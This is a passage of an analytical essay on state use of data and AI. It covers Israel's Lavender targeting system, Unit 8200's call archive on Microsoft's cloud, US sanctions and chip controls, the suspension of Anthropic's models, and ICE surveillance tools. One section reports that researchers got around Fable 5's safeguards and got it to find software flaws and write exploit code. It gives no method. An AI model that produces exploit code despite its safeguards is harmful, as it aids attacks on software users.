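The IDF's claim that Lavender is simply a database is the weakest part of its denial. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, and said the army had used it in May 2021. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not seem to deny using technology to produce targets at scale.

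The dispute about human review is harder to judge, because the IDF describes what its directives require while the officers describe what they did under pressure, and both could be accurate. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, finds that the evidence suggests the IDF prioritised speed over accuracy, but also notes that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems.

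The officers also contradict each other. One said that mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, yet the sweeping approval to use Lavender reportedly came about two weeks into the war. One said the limit of 20 civilians applied for most of his service, while another said it fell to five after a week and then rose again. Their general account is therefore more reliable than any single number in it. According to UN figures, more than half of those killed in the first month belonged to 1,340 families, which is consistent with the officers' account of a policy of bombing homes but does not show how the army chose which homes to bomb.

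Lavender probably mattered most because it made a much larger bombing campaign possible. By the officers' account, the army had never before bombed junior militants in their homes and could not have found so many of them by the old method. One officer defended the system because he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a fair comparison of two ways to choose the same targets, but the army used Lavender to choose many more.

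### The film and the government's response

In September 2026 Yuval Abraham, who wrote the Lavender report, and the filmmaker Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Israeli army's shorthand for collateral damage. The film features 24 disguised insiders, according to The New Indian Express' *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival*. The army replied that nobody could verify the insiders' identities and that only people select and approve strikes.

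Abraham answered that editors at the Guardian, which produced the film, had seen the raw material and verified the witnesses' identities. The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026) reports that the Israeli journalist Raviv Drucker remained doubtful because he had often found soldiers' stories inaccurate or impossible to check. Twenty-four witnesses are stronger evidence than six, but the film is not independent confirmation, because the same journalist gathered both sets of testimony and some witnesses may be in both.

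Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked the authorities to investigate and prosecute the witnesses for breaches of information security and criminal defamation, according to Excélsior's *Directores de "NAZA" acusados de "traición" en Israel*. He also wanted a law to strip citizenship from people who defame soldiers. Forty-three Israeli human rights organisations defended the filmmakers. The threats may discourage other soldiers from talking, and without soldiers' testimony the public would know very little about Lavender.

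### Whether legal review restrained the bombing

Israel argues that its enemy hid among civilians and that it took care to limit the harm to them. The officers partly agreed, saying that Hamas ran tunnels under hospitals and schools. Ofir says that army lawyers help validate targets and that estimates of civilian harm often led commanders to change or cancel strikes. He argued in November that an army indifferent to civilian harm would not make such estimates.

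The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* gives an example of how such estimates can save lives. A bomb that hits one side of a building may damage the house next door, while one from another direction would throw debris into open space. Software can compare the options quickly. The article also notes that Abraham's own 2024 report describes an estimate of civilian deaths as a condition for a strike.

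Ben Daniel (2026) replies in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that reviewing strikes one at a time shows almost nothing about their combined effect. According to one Israeli newspaper, the army chief told Netanyahu two days into the war that the air force had hit 1,500 targets and did not have 5,000 approved ones. Netanyahu reportedly answered that he did not care about targets and told him to bring down buildings. By 10 November the army had attacked 15,000 targets, an average of more than 400 a day.

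Ofir is right that an army that counts expected deaths may be trying to prevent them. But how much the count protects civilians depends on how many deaths the army allows and how accurately officers count. An American general who helped run the air war against Islamic State said that his limit for a low-level commander was usually zero civilian deaths, and that 15 would have required special permission. If the officers' figures are right, Israel routinely accepted that many for a foot soldier.

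More than 73,000 Palestinians had died by September 2026, according to Gaza's health ministry. Israeli military officials consider the total largely accurate and estimate that two to three civilians died for every militant, which would mean roughly 49,000 to 55,000 civilians. Nobody knows how many of them died because of Lavender. In September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide, which Israel denies. Whether Lavender's use was lawful is a separate question. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and a 20-second check of the target's sex would not meet that standard.

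In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court limited targeted killing in principle, requiring well-founded information about each target and an independent investigation after each attack on a suspected militant. The army has since identified more than 1,000 incidents from the Gaza war for examination and completed just over 150 assessments. In November 2026 Ofir first publicly mentioned indictments over conduct in Gaza, but UA.News' *Israel indicts military personnel over Gaza actions* reports that the army did not say how many there were or what offences they alleged. It is unclear whether any of them concerns the choice of a target.

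By April 2024, according to the officers, the army had stopped generating large numbers of junior targets to bomb in their family homes. The officers, none of whom mentioned an Israeli court, said it stopped because of American pressure, because it wanted to save bombs for a possible war in Lebanon, and because it had already damaged or destroyed most of the homes.

### The phone calls on Microsoft's servers

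*Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025, in the Guardian) reported that Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Nadella supported a plan to give the unit a separate area in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft says he did not know what kind of data the unit planned to store there.

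From 2022, Unit 8200 used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of millions of Palestinian calls a day on servers in the Netherlands and Ireland. Unlike the NSA's bulk phone programme, the archive held the conversations themselves, so officers could listen to calls a person had made before anyone suspected them. Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025) summarises what sources said the unit used the recordings for, including finding bombing targets, blackmailing people and justifying killings afterwards.

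In May 2025, after protests by its staff, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that its technology had helped harm people in Gaza. It opened a second review nine days after the Guardian's article of 6 August. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the article and had cut off a unit of Israel's defence ministry from some cloud storage and AI services. The unit had broken Microsoft's terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

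Smith explains in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft looked only at its own business records, not the unit's files, because it had promised customers privacy. He thanked the Guardian for information that the company could not have obtained itself. The privacy promise had also kept Microsoft from seeing what one customer was doing to millions of people, and without the leaks the company might never have enforced its rule.

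The withdrawal probably did not end the surveillance. Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Israel/OPT* that Unit 8200 planned to move the archive to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft continued to supply other products to the defence ministry. In October, Human Rights Watch (2025) and other rights groups published a letter urging the company to suspend any further business that contributed to abuses. The EFF, an American digital rights group, wrote to Google and Amazon about their work for Israel and got no substantive answer from either.

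Journalists exposed both Lavender and the archive, and Microsoft, an American company, took the clearest action against either. A company can enforce its terms on a foreign military more easily than on its own government, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon. Even so, Microsoft could only stop its own services, and a customer with enough money can usually find another supplier.

European data protection law might go further. It covers data that companies process in Europe whatever people's nationality, so it may give Palestinians some protection even though they cannot vote in Europe either. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has asked Ireland's data protection regulator to act against Microsoft over the archive, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

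## American control of payments, cloud services and chips as a means of pressure

Microsoft cut off Unit 8200 for breaking its terms of service. The American government can also order American companies to drop foreign customers for its own reasons, and many of those customers have no other supplier. It has used this power against the judges of an international court since 2025, and in June 2026 used it against every foreigner who relied on two of Anthropic's AI models.

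### Watching a network and shutting others out

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, trace this power to the way networks grow. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because a new member gains most by joining the hub that everyone else already uses. This concentrates power, whereas many people had expected global networks to spread it, since anyone could trade or communicate with anyone else. Once a hub dominates, leaving it is hard, even for a member who distrusts the government that controls it.

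A government with authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard could see into every cell. The government can also deny others access to the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. Its ability to do either depends on how much legal authority it has over the hub and on whether it has the laws and agencies to use that authority.

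SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks in more than 200 countries. Its messages record who is paying whom and how much, though SWIFT does not move the money itself. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly demanded large numbers of these messages. SWIFT had to comply because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia, within reach of American subpoenas. The New York Times revealed the programme in June 2006. In 2010 the European Parliament rejected an agreement to continue it, then accepted a revised version under which Europol, the EU's police agency, checks the American requests.

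The exclusion of Iranian banks from SWIFT is an example of the chokepoint effect. In March 2012 SWIFT disconnected about 30 of them, on the EU's orders and after pressure from the US Congress. It reconnected most of them after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme. In May 2018 Trump abandoned that agreement, which European governments wanted to keep, and restored sanctions. Farrell and Newman point out that many of the penalties applied to foreign companies with no presence in the United States. In August the EU responded by updating its Blocking Statute, a 1996 law meant to protect European companies from foreign sanctions, in part by forbidding them to comply. SWIFT still cut off several Iranian banks in November.

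European companies obeyed Washington largely because of the dollar. A Rotterdam bank that handles dollars usually needs an account with a bank in New York. If the Rotterdam bank serves a sanctioned customer, Washington can threaten to close that account, a penalty known as a secondary sanction. The bank will then probably drop the customer even if Dutch law allows it to continue, because few customers are worth as much to it as its dollar business.

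### The sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people accused of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Neither the United States nor Israel is among its 125 member states. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza. In February 2025 Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on people who took part in or helped with ICC cases against Americans or their allies.

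| Date | Added to the sanctions list |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The prosecutor, Karim Khan |
| June 2025 | Four judges |
| August 2025 | Two judges and two deputy prosecutors |
| December 2025 | Two judges |
| August 2026 | The court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer |
| October 2026 | The court itself |

The judges included citizens of Canada, France, Japan and Slovenia, all American allies. The US government also sanctioned three Palestinian human rights groups and a UN expert, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026).

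Trump's order forbids Americans to provide services to anyone on the list, and foreigners who do so risk secondary sanctions. People on the list have lost bank accounts, payments and digital services, and cannot enter the United States. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told Le Monde that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France.

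In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Brad Smith of Microsoft replied that the company had never ceased or suspended its services to the court. But Microsoft acknowledged the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout. Khan evidently lost the account, so the dispute is about who disconnected him and whether that counts as suspending services to the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package, and paid its staff's salaries months in advance in case it lost access to its banks.

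On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the entire International Criminal Court. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the goal was "crippling its ability to operate", according to JNS's *US sanctions entire International Criminal Court in The Hague*. He also told allies who rely on American troops for their defence to rein in the court. The Treasury issued licences that let the court keep operating until 7 April 2027.

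Eight allied governments, including Britain, Germany and Japan, said they strongly disagreed with the sanctions. The Coalition for the ICC's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) and Reboul's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026) both urged the EU to apply its Blocking Statute at once. In November, Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, called the statute a last resort, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). Anews' *EU Comission prepares for all scenarios to protect ICC amid US sanctions* (2026) reports that on 4 December the EU's justice commissioner still would not say whether the EU would use it, though he had told companies to keep serving the court. The Iranian case gives some reason to doubt that the statute would be enough, because a Dutch bank forbidden to drop the court could still lose its account in New York, and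 the statute could not restore it.

The United States argues that the International Criminal Court has no authority over citizens of countries that never joined it. The court claims authority over crimes committed on its members' territory, whoever commits them, just as France can try an American for a crime in Paris. Palestine joined the court in 2015. In 2023 the Biden administration gave the court evidence of Russian war crimes in Ukraine, although Russia is not a member either, so the United States does not seem to apply its objection consistently. It has a somewhat better argument about Palestine, which it does not recognise as a state.

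American law gives the president wide powers to sanction foreigners once he declares an emergency. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from enforcing Trump's order against two human rights advocates, on grounds of free speech, but both were Americans. Human Rights Watch and three other groups sued in August 2026 to overturn the sanctions regime. The listed judges can ask for reconsideration, but only from the Treasury, which put them on the list. Whatever the courts decide about their legality, the sanctions are abuse in the sense that they coerce people who have almost no way to contest them.

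Unlike the surveillance programmes, the sanctions were public from the start, because a threat only works if the target knows about it. This also makes them easier for voters to judge. Trump imposed similar sanctions on Khan's predecessor, Fatou Bensouda, in 2020, and Biden lifted them after winning that year's election.

### The week without intelligence for Ukraine

A government can also apply pressure by withdrawing help that another country depends on. On 28 February 2025 Trump and his vice-president, JD Vance, argued with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, in front of reporters at the White House. Trump suspended military aid three days later. On 5 March the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed that the United States had also stopped sharing intelligence.

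Ukraine had used American intelligence to aim its long-range weapons. Reports differed on whether the pause included warnings of incoming missiles. The US government also suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images. An American company, Maxar, took the images, but Ukrainian users got them through a US government programme, and Maxar said the government had made the decision.

Washington wanted Zelensky to commit to peace talks. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy, compared the pause in aid and intelligence to hitting a mule across the nose to get its attention. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States agreed the same day to restore both. Around that time Russian troops retook most of the territory Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. They had been attacking there for months, so it is unclear how much the pause contributed.

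The United States had no duty to give Ukraine intelligence. In that respect it treated Ukraine less harshly than the court, since American sanctions stop Europeans as well as Americans from dealing with a court in Europe. But Ukraine had planned its defence around American help and could not replace it within days, so a sudden withdrawal in the middle of the war put it under far more pressure than a refusal at the start would have.

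### How the chip controls work

The American controls on AI chips are easier to defend. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced them in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. They require a licence to sell China the most powerful chips and much of the equipment used to make them. BIS said it wanted to restrict China's access to chips "critical for military advantage". The controls also cover chips made outside the United States, because the United States claims authority over chips made with American software or equipment, and nearly every advanced chip depends on one or the other.

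BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, which many companies have used to train AI models, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. This gives it a TPP of about 15,800 (990 × 16), well above the 4,800 at which the main controls apply.

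In January 2025, in the last days of Biden's presidency, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Most other countries, including NATO members Poland and Portugal, faced a national limit of roughly 50,000 H100s up to 2027, though companies that met American security standards could get more. The rule was meant to stop chips reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and its closest allies.

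The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, two days before most of it was due to apply. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026 and notes that nobody ever enforced it. The tiers therefore did little direct harm, but they showed that Washington could rank its allies by decree.

The American government has also begun to bargain with its chip controls. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, an improved version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25 percent of the revenue. If the H200 would help the Chinese army, the payment would not prevent that.

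The new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. Exporters already needed licences for about 40 other countries and for companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country, wherever those companies operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

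The rule is also meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power they cannot buy. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to give companies from China or the other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to only about 760 H100s. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt. BIS says it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip limits on countries that tolerate evasion, so the rule puts pressure on governments as well as companies.

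The legal basis for all this is doubtful. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the American law firm WilmerHale, points out that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS had also backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. Some friendly countries may suffer too. Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for one of the rule's two exemptions, so those without the other will face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

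The new controls may well slow Chinese developers down. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of about six months, according to a person familiar with its operations. (SI is short for "super intelligence", the American government's new name for AI.) Analysts told Lin that Huawei's chips might fill part of the gap by 2027. Anthropic, which argues for an American lead of 12 to 24 months, has long supported controls on chips, and in June 2026 the government used the same kind of control on Anthropic.

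### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone.

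According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify a number of software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government has not published its own evidence.

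On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos again, and on 30 June it withdrew the order altogether. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for testing them. In a statement quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited his department's evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. It is certain that Washington restricted foreign access to frontier models and lifted the restriction after 18 days.

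The Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled technology, or its use over the internet as an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm saw some factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence services would use the models, but found no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreigner in the world. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

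The November chip rule also removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. But the government can issue another letter like the one in June whenever it chooses, and foreign customers would again have little influence over whether or when they got access back.

### How to tell denial from coercion

The best argument for this kind of power is that it can keep dangerous tools from people who would misuse them. In October 2019 the United States required licences for sales of American technology to Xinjiang's police and eight Chinese technology companies, including the camera maker Hikvision. It is clearly right to refuse to sell camera parts to a government that plans to use the cameras to put people in camps, even if it buys the parts elsewhere.

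Defenders also argue that sanctions can replace force. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015 partly to escape sanctions. But after Trump restored the sanctions in 2018, Iran enriched far more uranium, and in June 2025 the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Sanctions probably work best as a substitute for force when the target believes that complying will end them.

The objection is that a president can use the same tools against almost anyone. Trump sanctioned the court with the emergency powers and Treasury list that presidents use against terrorists and drug traffickers. He did not need a new law, and banks already had software to check their customers against the list. Each justified use of these powers helps keep the list and the software in working order for the next president, who may use them against other targets.

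A reasonable test for telling denial from coercion is whether the thing withheld would itself help the target attack people or violate their rights. If so, withholding it is denial, which makes sense even if the target never changes its mind. Otherwise, the government is using the loss to force a decision, which is coercion.

| Target | What the United States withheld | Would it help the target do such harm? | What would restore it |
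|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI companies | Chips and computing power | Possibly, through weapons, hacking and surveillance | No stated condition, though Trump accepted a share of revenue for the H200 |
| Foreign users of Fable and Mythos | Access to both models | Only for the few who would use them to attack | Lower risk of misuse, by Lutnick's account |
| Ukraine | Intelligence and satellite images | No, it was defending itself | A commitment to peace talks |
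| The ICC | Banking, software and other services | No | An end to its cases against Americans and, in practice, Israelis |

A trial before independent judges is not an attack, and the accused can answer the charges. Rubio might reply that a bank account helps the court harm Americans by prosecuting them, but the test would be worthless if a government could call any decision it disliked a harm.

Coercion is sometimes justified. The sanctions on Russian banks after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine were coercive, but they pressed Russia to stop something that international law forbids. To satisfy the United States, the court would have to drop cases that its members set it up to hear.

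Denying access can also affect too many people. The June order may have kept Mythos from a few hostile intelligence services, but it applied the same restriction to Canadian office workers.

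## AI tools in American immigration enforcement since 2025

The American government also uses its technological lead on foreigners inside the United States. Trump returned to office in January 2025 promising mass deportations. Since then, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), has acquired software that finds people, identifies them on the street and combines records from other agencies. Most of ICE's targets are noncitizens, who cannot vote, but some of its tools cover citizens too.

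The government's lead over these people comes from records they could hardly avoid creating. Anyone who files a tax return, applies for a visa or crosses the border gives the government an address or a photograph, and usually cannot find out who later uses it.

### The main tools

In April 2025 ICE gave Palantir, an American data company, a contract of about $30 million to build the Immigration Lifecycle Operating System, or ImmigrationOS. Axios' *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* (2025) reports that it would help ICE track deportations, visa overstays and people who leave on their own. ICE also wanted it to help decide whom to arrest first. OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir* reports that ICE claimed an urgent need and added the work to an existing contract, which let it avoid competitive bidding.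 It is unclear how the software ranks people, or how much of the ranking uses AI.

More is known about another Palantir tool, Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting (ELITE). *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in the department's public AI inventory, says the tool uses generative AI to extract addresses from documents such as arrest records and warrants. According to a user guide obtained by the news site 404 Media and cited in Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, ELITE puts possible targets on a map, with a file on each person and a score for how reliable the address is, so officers can choose a neighbourhood where many targets live. Some of its data comes from the federal health department.

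Since May 2025, ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) have used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people by their faces or fingerprints. An officer points the phone at someone, and the app compares the face with about 200 million images. It can return the person's name, date of birth, nationality and immigration number, and show whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*.

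ICE has also prepared a version of Mobile Fortify for local police officers who enforce immigration law for it. Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) describes a privacy document outlining the plan. The local version searches more than 250 million records, and more than 1,000 police agencies could eventually use it, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*. Local officers see less than ICE does. They receive either an instruction not to detain the person for ICE or a code for requesting more information from ICE.

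### From a tax return to an arrest

Suppose a man ignored an order to leave the country in 2018 but has filed a tax return every year since. Ignoring such an order can be a crime, and tax law lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) disclose some information for criminal investigations. In summer 2025 ICE asked the IRS for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. If the man was among them and his name and taxpayer number matched the tax records, the IRS computers returned his address without anyone reviewing his case.

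ICE might have found him without the IRS. ELITE could take an address from an old arrest record and put him on its map. Officers could then go to his street and scan the faces of men who resembled him until the app returned his name and the order against him.

An officer would decide whether to arrest him. He could ask an immigration judge to reopen his case, but immigration judges work for the Justice Department, and ICE could deport him under the old order before the judge ruled. He would probably never learn that the IRS had disclosed his address, so he could hardly contest the disclosure himself.

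Suppose the officers also scan his neighbour, an American citizen. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reports from an internal document that she cannot refuse, and that the government will keep her photograph for 15 years even if the app finds no match. If the app wrongly matches her to a foreigner, a birth certificate may not help. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that a match was "definitive" and that officers could ignore evidence of citizenship.

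Federal rules require extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, which Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) describes as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The Mobile Fortify app is in that category, but DHS began using it before finishing an impact assessment, an independent review or an appeals process. The privacy group EPIC (2025) and other organisations objected that ICE had not separately assessed the app's effect on privacy. ICE's privacy office held that assessments of older systems covered the local version.

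DHS decided that ELITE was not high-impact. That is hard to accept, because an address determines whose home officers go to, even though it may not determine whether they arrest someone.

### Where AI does the work

| Task | Method | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting addresses from arrest records and warrants | Generative AI | ICE officers looking for targets |
| Summarising tips from the public | A large language model | Analysts on ICE's tip line |
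| Identifying a face | Computer vision | The officer on the street |
| Finding a taxpayer's address | Matching names and numbers | ICE |
| Investigating student protesters | Analysts reviewing lists of names | State Department officials |

AI mainly saves labour in these tasks. In its entry *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, DHS says the summaries help analysts grasp a tip before they read it in full. Face recognition also makes new searches possible, since no officer could compare a stranger's face with 200 million photographs. But the IRS exchange needed no AI, so a company's ban on using its models for domestic mass surveillance, like the one Anthropic wanted to keep in its Pentagon contract, would not have prevented it.

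### Known errors

In spring 2025 DHS compared about 1.3 million foreign students with an FBI database of arrests and other police records and found about 6,400 matches. It then cancelled thousands of students' records in the system that tracks their right to study, including those of students whose charges had been dropped. Students sued across the country, and in late April DHS began to restore the records. The matches may often have been accurate, but DHS was wrong to treat an entry in a police database as a reason to cancel someone's status without checking what had happened in the case.

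DHS does not seem to have published an error rate for Mobile Fortify's scans on the street. In one case that 404 Media documented, the app gave two different wrong names for a woman whom agents had detained, but one case cannot establish an error rate. Biometric Update's *ICE's facial recognition app raises alarms over expansion of domestic surveillance* quotes Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union calling face recognition "notoriously unreliable".

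The size of the database is a reason for concern even if the software is very accurate. Suppose the software had a one-in-a-billion chance (an invented figure) of mistaking someone for any given stranger. With 250 million photographs in the database, it would wrongly match about 22 percent of the people who were not in it. A stricter setting would produce fewer wrong matches but miss more people who were in the database.

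By October 2025, the news organisation ProPublica had counted more than 170 US citizens held by immigration agents. The agents accused many of them of assault or obstruction, and nobody knows how many were held because of software.

### The courts and the tax records

Congress restricted access to tax records after the Watergate scandal of the 1970s, when Nixon's White House tried to use them against his enemies. Under the law, ICE may get an address from the IRS for a criminal investigation only if it supplies the taxpayer's name and address. Only officials "personally and directly engaged" in that investigation may receive the information.

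The IRS disclosed 47,289 addresses, slightly under 4 percent of those ICE requested. It found 42,695 of them by matching names and taxpayer numbers, without checking whether ICE had supplied a real address, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). The IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, and some entries read "Unknown Address". ICE also named the same employee as the contact for all 1.28 million people. Spending one minute on each person would have taken that employee more than ten years of full-time work.

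In November 2025 a federal judge in Washington ordered the IRS to stop the exchange. In February 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts barred ICE and DHS from using the addresses they had received about six months earlier. The government appealed both orders, and a court was due to hear arguments on the Massachusetts order in October.

On 11 February the IRS admitted that it had disclosed some addresses in response to incomplete requests. It estimated that this affected fewer than 5 percent of the disclosures, which would be at most about 2,360 people. Two weeks later the judge in Washington found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,000 times (Farrell, 2026, *IRS Broke Law 42K Times By Giving Info To ICE, Judge Says*). The IRS counted only requests with visibly defective addresses, while the judge's figure is close to the number of disclosures made without checking the address. The law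 requires ICE to supply an address, so the judge's count is probably the better measure of how often the IRS ignored the requirement.

In February 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the written agreement between the IRS and ICE was probably lawful, because the law allows the IRS to disclose addresses in response to proper requests. In September it held that the procedure the IRS actually followed was probably unlawful. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports that the judges called one of the government's arguments "weak sauce" and warned of criminal penalties for wilful disclosure. ICE can still request addresses for individual investigations. DHS said it would keep using "all available legal tools" to find people with final deportation orders, according to MundoNow's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With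 ICE* (2026).

The government has had more success with health records. In July 2025 the agency that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, agreed to give ICE access to enrollees' details. A federal judge in California blocked the sharing for 20 states that August. In December he let ICE have basic information, such as the addresses of people in the country unlawfully, but not their medical records.

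### The students and scholars

The United States has asked most visa applicants for their social media usernames since 2019, and since June 2025 it has told student applicants to make their profiles public. In March 2025 press reports described a State Department programme called "Catch and Revoke" as an AI system that would search foreign students' posts for support for Hamas. In the cable of that name, the department told consular officers to monitor visa holders through the government's law enforcement systems, and generally to cancel visas that their holders had misused. The department may also have used AI, but human analysts did much of the work that later came before a court.

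The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2025) described ICE's review of student protesters in its judgment in *AAUP v. Rubio*, a case brought by the American Association of University Professors and a society of Middle East scholars. In March 2025 DHS leaders told Peter Hatch, a senior ICE intelligence official, to review student protesters listed on Canary Mission, a private website that names more than 5,000 people whom it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Hatch moved analysts from counterterrorism and other work to get through the names quickly. They wrote reports on fewer than 5 percent of the people they reviewed, or at most about 250. ICE's investigators sent the reports to the State Department, which decided what to do.

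One report, on the lawful permanent resident Yunseo Chung, appeared the day after a demonstration at Barnard College that had led to charges against her, including trespass. That evening an official signed a letter to the State Department listing how she had violated Trump's executive orders on antisemitism, although such orders instruct officials and are not criminal laws. ICE also arrested Mahmoud Khalil, a leader of the protests at Columbia University, and held him for more than three months.

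After a two-week trial, Judge William Young, a Reagan appointee, ruled on 30 September 2025 that the policy violated the First Amendment right to free speech. He found that officials meant to "target a few for speaking out" and frighten others into silence. One professor, a permanent resident, testified that she had stopped attending protests and given up research on Palestine.

In January 2026 Young set the policy aside. He also told the government to treat any change in the immigration status of the groups' members as retaliation unless it could show a proper reason, as Bloomberg Government's *Noem, Rubio Slammed for ‘Breathtaking’ Free Speech Plot* reports. An appeals court suspended that protection. The government filed its latest brief in October, and in late November the case still had no date for oral argument, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association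 of University Professors v. Rubio*.

A judge in California reached a similar conclusion in August 2026, in a case that Stanford's student newspaper brought. Higher Ed Dive's *Trump admin reignites court battle over student deportations based on speech* reports that the government has appealed that ruling too.

Rubio relies on a 1952 immigration law that lets the government deport foreigners whose presence could have serious consequences for foreign policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests*. The law generally protects lawful speech but lets the secretary of state override that protection for a compelling foreign policy reason. The outcome of the appeals will probably depend on how far the Constitution limits the override and how much power courts have to intervene.

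### Which claims the evidence supports

The government says it is enforcing laws Congress passed, using data it may lawfully hold. This is true of much of its work. Congress made people who overstay their visas deportable, and tax law allows some disclosures. A quick scan could also spare a citizen hours in custody while officers work out who she is.

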